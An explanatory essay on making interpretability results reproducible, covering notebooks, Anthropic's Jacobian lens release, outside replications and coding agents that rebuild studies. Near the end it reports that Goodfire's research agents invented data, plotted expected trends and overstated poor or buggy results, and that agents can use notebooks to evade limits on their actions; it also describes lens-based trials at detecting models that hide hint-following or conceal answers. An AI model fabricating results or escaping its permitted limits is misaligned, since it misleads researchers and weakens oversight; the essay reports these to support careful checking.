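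A container, a file that holds the operating system, Python and all the packages, lasts longer because later updates to Colab can't affect it. Google publishes Colab's own environment in this form, so authors can start from that. Containers are more work mainly for readers, who have to install container software and find a suitable GPU instead of clicking a link. The container also doesn't include the GPU or its driver, and very old software may not work with new chips. A container therefore makes more sense as a backup for the Colab notebook than as a replacement.

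Neither precaution helps if the model or the data disappears. Missing data files caused most of the failures among the *Nature* notebooks, so authors should put the weights and inputs in a permanent archive. Kashiwa and colleagues preferred Zenodo, a research archive, to GitHub because copies on Zenodo are fixed in time and have permanent identifiers. A 0.3-gigabyte SAE is easy to archive, but a 170-gigabyte set of transcoders is much harder. Authors also may not have permission to redistribute somebody else's model, in which case they can at least archive the activations behind the main figure and record the exact version of the model.

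Authors can also schedule automatic runs of a notebook. QuantEcon, a project that publishes economics lectures as notebooks, tests its notebooks on Colab every week. When one fails, the system posts a *Colab Execution Failure Report* with instructions to read the logs and fix the problem. Somebody still has to make the fix, and a test that needs a GPU costs money. Colab offers scheduled runs only to subscribers on its Pro+ plan.

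A scheduled run that only looks for errors would miss the changes in TransformerLens. The Dallas notebook could include a line that stops it if the main result has moved:

```python
assert abs(austin_probability - 0.441) < 0.01
```

It should have a similar second line for one of the contributions, because the probability alone would not reveal a change in the weight processing.

A small analysis can run entirely in the reader's browser, as *Transformer Explainer* does with GPT-2. The author then doesn't have to pay for a server, and updates to Colab don't affect the analysis. But the reader's computer has to download and run everything, which is impractical for most models with billions of parameters. A browser notebook is better suited to exploring saved activations than to computing new ones.

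Coding agents have made notebooks much easier to repair. Moving a small notebook from TensorFlow 1 to a current framework used to take a patient volunteer, but an agent can now probably do most of it. Agents can also fix import errors and incompatible packages, which stopped four of the 15 failed *Nature* notebooks. They can't recreate measurements that nobody uploaded, so the 11 notebooks with missing data would mostly stay broken.

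An agent also needs a way to check that its repair is correct. If an author asks it only to make the notebook run, it could choose the new TransformerLens loader, leave out the extra line, and produce a notebook that runs but gives wrong attributions. Saved outputs solve much of this problem because the agent can compare its results with the original numbers. Keeping them takes almost no effort, and people can still read them if the repair fails. An author who has time for only one precaution should probably save the outputs, preferably with a list of the package versions that produced them.

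### Comparing notebooks with interactive articles

Interactive articles also stop working. News organisations made many of their early interactive graphics with Adobe Flash, and readers lost access to them in ordinary browsers after Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Figures that depend on a live server are even more fragile.

The Distill articles had an easier job than their notebooks, since they only had to display images that already existed. A fairer comparison looks at the same activity in both formats:

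| What the reader wants to do | Interactive article | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| See the published result | Works while the page is online | Works while the file is online, if the author saved the outputs |
| Explore options that the authors chose | Keeps working if the authors stored the results | Usually needs working libraries |
| Try a new input | Needs a live server or a model in the browser | Needs working libraries, the model and often a GPU |

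The second row shows the article's clearest advantage. Distill's readers can still explore hundreds of stored images, whereas a notebook with saved outputs usually shows one result for each step. An author can narrow this gap by saving results for several settings, but this makes the file larger.

Neither notebooks nor interactive figures work reliably on new inputs without maintenance. A broken notebook is often easier to repair, because it contains the code for the analysis. Other people could adapt Lucid to newer frameworks without its authors' help. If the server behind an interactive figure disappears, other people can repair the figure only if its owners had published the code and the model.

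## Testing whether outsiders can check the claim

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a new interpretability method, the Jacobian lens, with an interactive article, a code repository and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. A shorter post, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduced the findings to general readers. Outsiders soon began testing the method. Some used only the text, some used the code, and some downloaded finished lenses instead of fitting their own.

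### What the Jacobian lens measures

The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies a model's output weights, $W_U$, to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This works well only if the earlier layer represents a concept along the same direction as the final layer does.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for differences in direction. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the stream at layer $\ell$ would affect each number in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. It varies from prompt to prompt, so they average it over 1,000 prompts:

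$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

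Here is an example with invented numbers, leaving out the normalisation. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output weights are $(1, 0)$ for "euro" and $(0, 1)$ for "Italy". The model is partway through a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, and its activation is $(2, 1)$. The logit lens gives "euro" a score of 2 and "Italy" a score of 1. But suppose that the first number at this layer mostly affects the second number at the final layer:

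$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian lens reads "Italy", the step that the model needs before it can answer.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the answer is "red" and the hidden step is "Mars". The lens shows "color" in the earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". When the researchers swapped one hidden word for another, the model's answer changed to match more often if they used directions from this lens rather than from older lenses.

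They conclude that language models have something like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for information that many parts of the brain can use at once. This claim goes much further than saying that the lens works. They tested it mainly on Claude models, so outsiders have to look for similar results in open models.

### What Anthropic released

The article includes a version of the viewer that the team used in its research. For a few prompts, readers can see the lens's top word at every token and layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The article also provides pseudocode and long appendices that compare the lens with competing methods.

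Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* repository has code for fitting and applying a lens, a notebook that demonstrates both, and the prompts from the article's experiments and evaluations. Anyone can reuse these under an open licence. The README starts with a notice: "Reference implementation. Not maintained and not accepting contributions." Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool for studying attention heads, has the same notice, and the company does not commit to fixing even security problems in it.

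If a new version of a package breaks the notebook, readers will have to repair their own copies. That is tolerable for a method that takes only a few hundred lines of code, but it would be a serious drawback in a large library. Neuronpedia has taken over the regular upkeep. It runs the demonstration, offers finished lenses for models as large as Llama 70B, and accepts lenses from other people.

### A replication from an advance draft

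Anthropic sent Nanda's group a draft of the article and asked Nanda for a public review. The group fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and replicated several of its findings. This is a real replication because the group used a different model, although Nanda was not a complete outsider, having once worked on Anthropic's interpretability team.

The group used 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass, a calculation of how a later layer depends on earlier ones, for each prompt and each dimension of the stream:

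$$\text{backward passes} = \text{prompts} \times \text{dimensions}.$$

For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, 1,000 prompts would need 768,000 passes and 25 would need 19,200. Readers of the article could tell that using only 25 prompts was fairly safe, because Gurnee and colleagues had tested different numbers and found that 10 were enough to beat the older lenses. Nanda's group also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, and the lens seemed reasonable, although the group did not check it closely.

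According to Nanda, a coding agent given the paper replicated the method fairly well, but people should check what it produces. The article's appendices on the details of the method and on how to evaluate a lens helped the most. The evaluations were harder to get right than the lens. They also have to suit the model, since a lens can't reveal a hidden step in a question the model can't answer.

The group then found something not in the article. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These appeared in the lens when the text was ambiguous, for example at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," and words such as "song" and "poem" soon followed. When the researchers suppressed the Chinese phrases, the model got worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. Nanda calls the result preliminary,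 because the phrases may only accompany confusion and suppressing anything can damage a model. The article's viewer does not cover Qwen, so readers could not have made this discovery with it.

The replication also found weaker support for one argument that the model uses a separate intermediate step. If the model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a sceptic could say that it has no separate step for France, only a general direction for French things that raises both "France" and "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues answered this by showing that, in the relevant layers, swapping the country changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the capital. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well. Nanda still finds the sceptical explanation unlikely, partly because it doesn't easily explain other experiments in the article.

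### A beginner's test on GPT-2

A self-described beginner reached a much more negative conclusion after using AI-written code to rebuild the Jacobian lens on an Intel Mac and compare it with the logit lens on GPT-2. Excluding the last layer, where the two lenses are identical, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. At the other GPT-2 Medium layer, the two were one place apart in the ranking.

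The code was probably correct. The beginner replaced $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix and got exactly the same output as the logit lens, as the formula requires. They also nudged the network's activations and compared the effects with the calculated Jacobian. The largest relative error was less than one in a million.

The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to produce. The Jacobian lens came last, as it had in a similar comparison that Gurnee and colleagues made on Claude. In that comparison, it ranked the token lower than the logit lens did through most of the network, and lower than the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction, did at every layer. The article calls this "a feature rather than a defect". On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, which is excellent next-token prediction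 but hides the step the reader wants to see.

Next-token agreement is therefore not a fair test of the article's claim, and the GPT-2 result mostly agrees with the published one. In their survey, Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between the older lenses, which mainly estimate what the model will output next, and the Jacobian lens, which describes how an activation can influence the output. A fair test uses questions with a known hidden word and measures how highly each lens ranks that word. Gurnee and colleagues did this with six kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, poetry and misspelt words, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six.

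The beginner's second test is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens predicted the next five tokens, since the Jacobian lens takes later tokens into account. The Jacobian lens did worse again, and in GPT-2 Medium the gap grew from 5 nats (a unit of log-probability) at the first token to 7 at the fifth. But this test is also imperfect, because a lens could correctly detect that the model represents Mars even if the model never outputs "Mars".

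GPT-2 may also be an unfavourable model for the comparison. The developers of the tuned lens found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens has less to correct there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two other families of older models. Size could matter too, because Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and leave open whether small ones have a workspace. GPT-2 Small probably can't answer many questions that involve a hidden step.

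Leaving out early tokens when fitting the lens also seems to matter much more for GPT-2 than for Claude. When the beginner left out the first 32 tokens of each passage, the correct token's average rank in GPT-2's early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400, though the lens still did worse in the comparison at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues had tried leaving out early tokens on Claude and found no meaningful improvement. Nanda's group skipped the first four on Qwen because their activations were unusually large. Someone who fits a lens to a new model should probably try leaving out early tokens before drawing conclusions.

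In another variation, the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in $J_\ell$, and the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, the lens produced only nine different top tokens, all of them generic filler. Common tokens are often a decent guess, so the score improved even though the lens's output no longer depended on the text.

The beginner was right to distrust that result, but the headline that the lens "does not work" on GPT-2 is too strong. Testing whether it works would require hidden-word questions that GPT-2 can answer. The repository's evaluation prompts would be a sensible starting point.

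### Trials with finished lenses

An outsider can test whether the lens helps with a particular task without fitting one. A commenter on Nanda's review downloaded Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B and tested whether it could detect a model that silently followed hints. Before seeing the results, the commenter chose the analysis and the margin by which the lens had to outperform a baseline that looked only at which words appeared in the transcript. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 and the baseline scored 0.690. The 0.056 difference was smaller than the required margin, so the commenter concluded that the lens had no proven advantage over reading the transcript.

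The commenter also ran the detector on control inputs with nothing to find, and reported that it stayed at chance. It scored 0.591, with an uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659. That whole range is above 0.5, which is chance on the usual scale for detectors, so the detector may have found a little structure that wasn't there. The commenter shared the materials, so others can investigate this.

Another outside team used the lens to look for signs that a model was concealing something on subjects such as Taiwan. China-related prompts unrelated to the model's guidelines produced 89% of the signal. The team had also predicted that the signal would fall after they trained the model to believe the approved answers, since it would no longer be lying, but the signal rose. Their detector apparently responded more to the topic than to concealment.

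Neither result contradicts the article directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to help monitor models, but say they would not rely on it alone. These trials support that caution with measurements, and having finished lenses made the trials easy enough for a commenter to run one.

A downloaded lens may not suit every study. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which examines AI agents that give in to a majority, used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama. The Gemma lens was for the base model, but the study used the chat version, so the researchers fitted their own lens from 100 passages and kept the downloaded one for a secondary comparison. If they had not noticed the difference, the downloaded lens would still have produced plausible words.

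One outsider used a finished lens to make *The Jacobian lens*, a web lesson that runs a small Qwen model in the reader's browser and lets the reader turn the lens on and off. Anthropic's release thus led to an interactive explanation that the company did not have to make itself.

### What the code settles

The formula for $J_\ell$ can be read in more than one way. In a passage of 128 tokens, the first token can affect 128 positions, including its own, while the last can affect only one. A programmer could weight every pair of positions equally, or could average over the positions each token affects and then over the tokens, which gives much more weight to tokens near the end.

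The two methods produce different lenses. With equal weights, a token's effect on its own position accounts for 128 of the 8,256 pairs, or about 1.6% of the weight. With the second method, it accounts for about 4.2%. The article's pseudocode and the README both show that Anthropic's program adds up the effects on all positions and then averages over tokens. For passages of the same length, this is equivalent to equal weights, apart from a constant that the normalisation removes.

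Readers can also use the text to settle a detail that the code leaves unclear. The main formula and the README both measure effects on the final layer, but according to an appendix, the Sonnet 4.5 lens used throughout the article stops one layer earlier because the last layer sometimes adds noise. Someone who runs the code as the README describes may therefore get a slightly different lens from the one behind the figures, though Gurnee and colleagues found that the choice made little difference.

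Code is most valuable when an outsider's result differs from the original. *JLence* reconstructs the method on a Mac for Qwen and Gemma models. Its author wrote that no public code existed, so he or she worked from the description. Three exact checks confirmed the calculation, as did a comparison against real nudges, which agreed to within about 2%. These checks can show that the program does what its author intended, but not that it implements the same method as Anthropic's. *Silent Dissent* could check both by comparing its version with Anthropic's code, and the two matched to within $10^{-8}$ on the same model.

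Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came without code, so outsiders had to rebuild its method. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* documents one attempt, on Llama 3.1. Another outsider tried Llama 3.3 70B and got mostly similar results, except that the emotion measured at the start of the assistant's reply had a correlation of 0.63 with the user's emotion in Llama, compared with only 0.11 in Claude. The models may differ, or the two teams may have measured emotion in slightly different ways. With the original code, the second outsider could have run both versions on Llama to check whether the measurements explained the gap.

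Other researchers built on the code. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately planted quirks, fitted its lenses with Anthropic's program and released both its modified copy and the lenses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* extends the method by sorting activations into eight groups and averaging the Jacobian separately for each. This reuse shows that the release is useful, but it provides little independent evidence that the original code is correct.

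The article was still the most important resource for deciding what to test. The beginner had a working lens and Anthropic's code to compare it with, but chose a measure on which Gurnee and colleagues had already reported a loss. Nanda's group used the article's evaluations and learned much more about its claim.

### Whether agents make released code unnecessary

Coding agents can rebuild methods from papers well but not perfectly, so publishing the code is still useful. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time.

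*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) argues that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent check whether its evidence supports a paper's claims. It presents a workflow built around the individual claims, which matched all 158 recorded targets in 12 runs over four papers. However, repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, so two successful runs may not have tested the same things.

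*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) measured the value of code more directly by hiding more and more of a paper's code from the agents. Their success fell quickly, and they relied increasingly on the text. Agents have improved a lot since then, so a repeat would probably find a smaller drop. But even a perfect programmer can't recover a choice the paper never mentions. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) says a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it. An agent could reasonably guess either method of averaging to fill the gap in the Jacobian formula.

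### Agents that redo interpretability studies

Scoring an agent on interpretability is harder because the result is often a description in words. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published analyses of how a model performs a task. In the best-known one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved and explained what each group did. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components and asked it to work out their roles. The agent could use TransformerLens to look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations.

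The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the published explanations. Two findings made this result less impressive. Another system did about as well after receiving a fixed set of results and answering in one go, without designing any experiments. Claude also recited the layer and number of many of the heads from memory when the researchers asked it directly about the Mary and John task. They could easily have missed this, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and usually avoided the original paper's terms.

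They then tested whether the agent was using its evidence by mixing random noise into the experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of each result, so it was not just reciting from memory. Below that level, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it could still detect the real pattern or because it filled the gaps from memory.

Some of the disagreements were due to errors or oversimplifications in the original papers. Researchers had described one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Scoring the agent against the published label would have penalised it for noticing this.

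An agent's agreement with a paper is weak evidence if the agent may already know the answer. This was not much of a worry for the Jacobian lens in July 2026, because it was so new. Models trained later may have learned Anthropic's code, and a version they write "from scratch" could repeat its mistakes. Testing a claim on a model with no published answer avoids part of the problem.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. On five tasks, human experts' groups of heads scored better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups scored in between on average. Anyone can run the test on a model with public weights.

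### Notebooks and harnesses for agents

A user runs MechInterp-Replication, the harness behind Zach Goldfine's draft replication of the emotions paper, by giving Claude Code or Codex a single prompt that names a paper and a model. A MacBook is enough for small models. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues hoped the harness would also start producing code and notebooks so that others could quickly re-run a replication. Without them, someone who doubts the agent's result can't easily check it, just like a reader of a paper published without code.

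Goodfire's researchers say in *You and Your Research Agent* that their most important lesson was to give agents a live notebook. An agent that runs ordinary scripts has to reload a large model after every small mistake, but in a notebook it can correct one cell and carry on. Goodfire's open tool for this, *Scribe*, automatically records all of the agent's code and output in a notebook, so a person can see what the agent tried. Agents can use the notebook to get around the usual limits on what they may do, so it is safer to run *Scribe* on an isolated machine.

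The record matters because Goodfire's agents were biased towards reporting success. When a problem blocked an experiment, they sometimes invented data and plotted the trend that the researchers expected. They also described poor results as meaningful, and accepted an accuracy of 100% that was due to a bug. Goodfire uses a second model to criticise the first, but human checking remained the main bottleneck. The models in that post are now old, and newer ones may make these mistakes less often. A reviewer should still open the notebook, since invented data can produce a convincing chart.

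Agents can also check the original researchers' work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that evaluates interpretability research by examining its code and data alongside the paper. The system agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers had missed. If researchers publish only an article, an agent can rebuild the method and see whether it gets a similar result, but it can't find which line of the original code was wrong.

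Agents have thus reduced how much work released code saves, but the code is no less valuable as a record of what the authors did, and agents have made that record much easier to read and test.

### A checklist for judging a release

Readers can answer the first four questions below in a few minutes without running anything. An agent can do much of the work of answering the rest, but a person should look at some of the raw outputs, as the beginner did with the nine filler tokens.

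| Question | Answer for the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|
| What result would count against the claim? | The lens ranks known hidden words no higher than older lenses do |
| Can outsiders run the model that the claim is about? | No, but they can try open models |
| Do the authors report a test on which the method does badly? | Yes, next-token agreement |
| Who will fix the release if it breaks? | Nobody at Anthropic has promised to fix the code; Neuronpedia runs the demonstration |
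| Does it include the evaluation prompts as well as the method? | Yes |
| Is there a simple case with a known answer? | Yes, an identity matrix must give exactly the logit lens |
| Does the method beat a cheap baseline on the reader's own task? | Not by the required margin in the test on silent hints |
| Has anyone replicated the main results on another model? | Yes, several of them on Qwen 3.6 27B |
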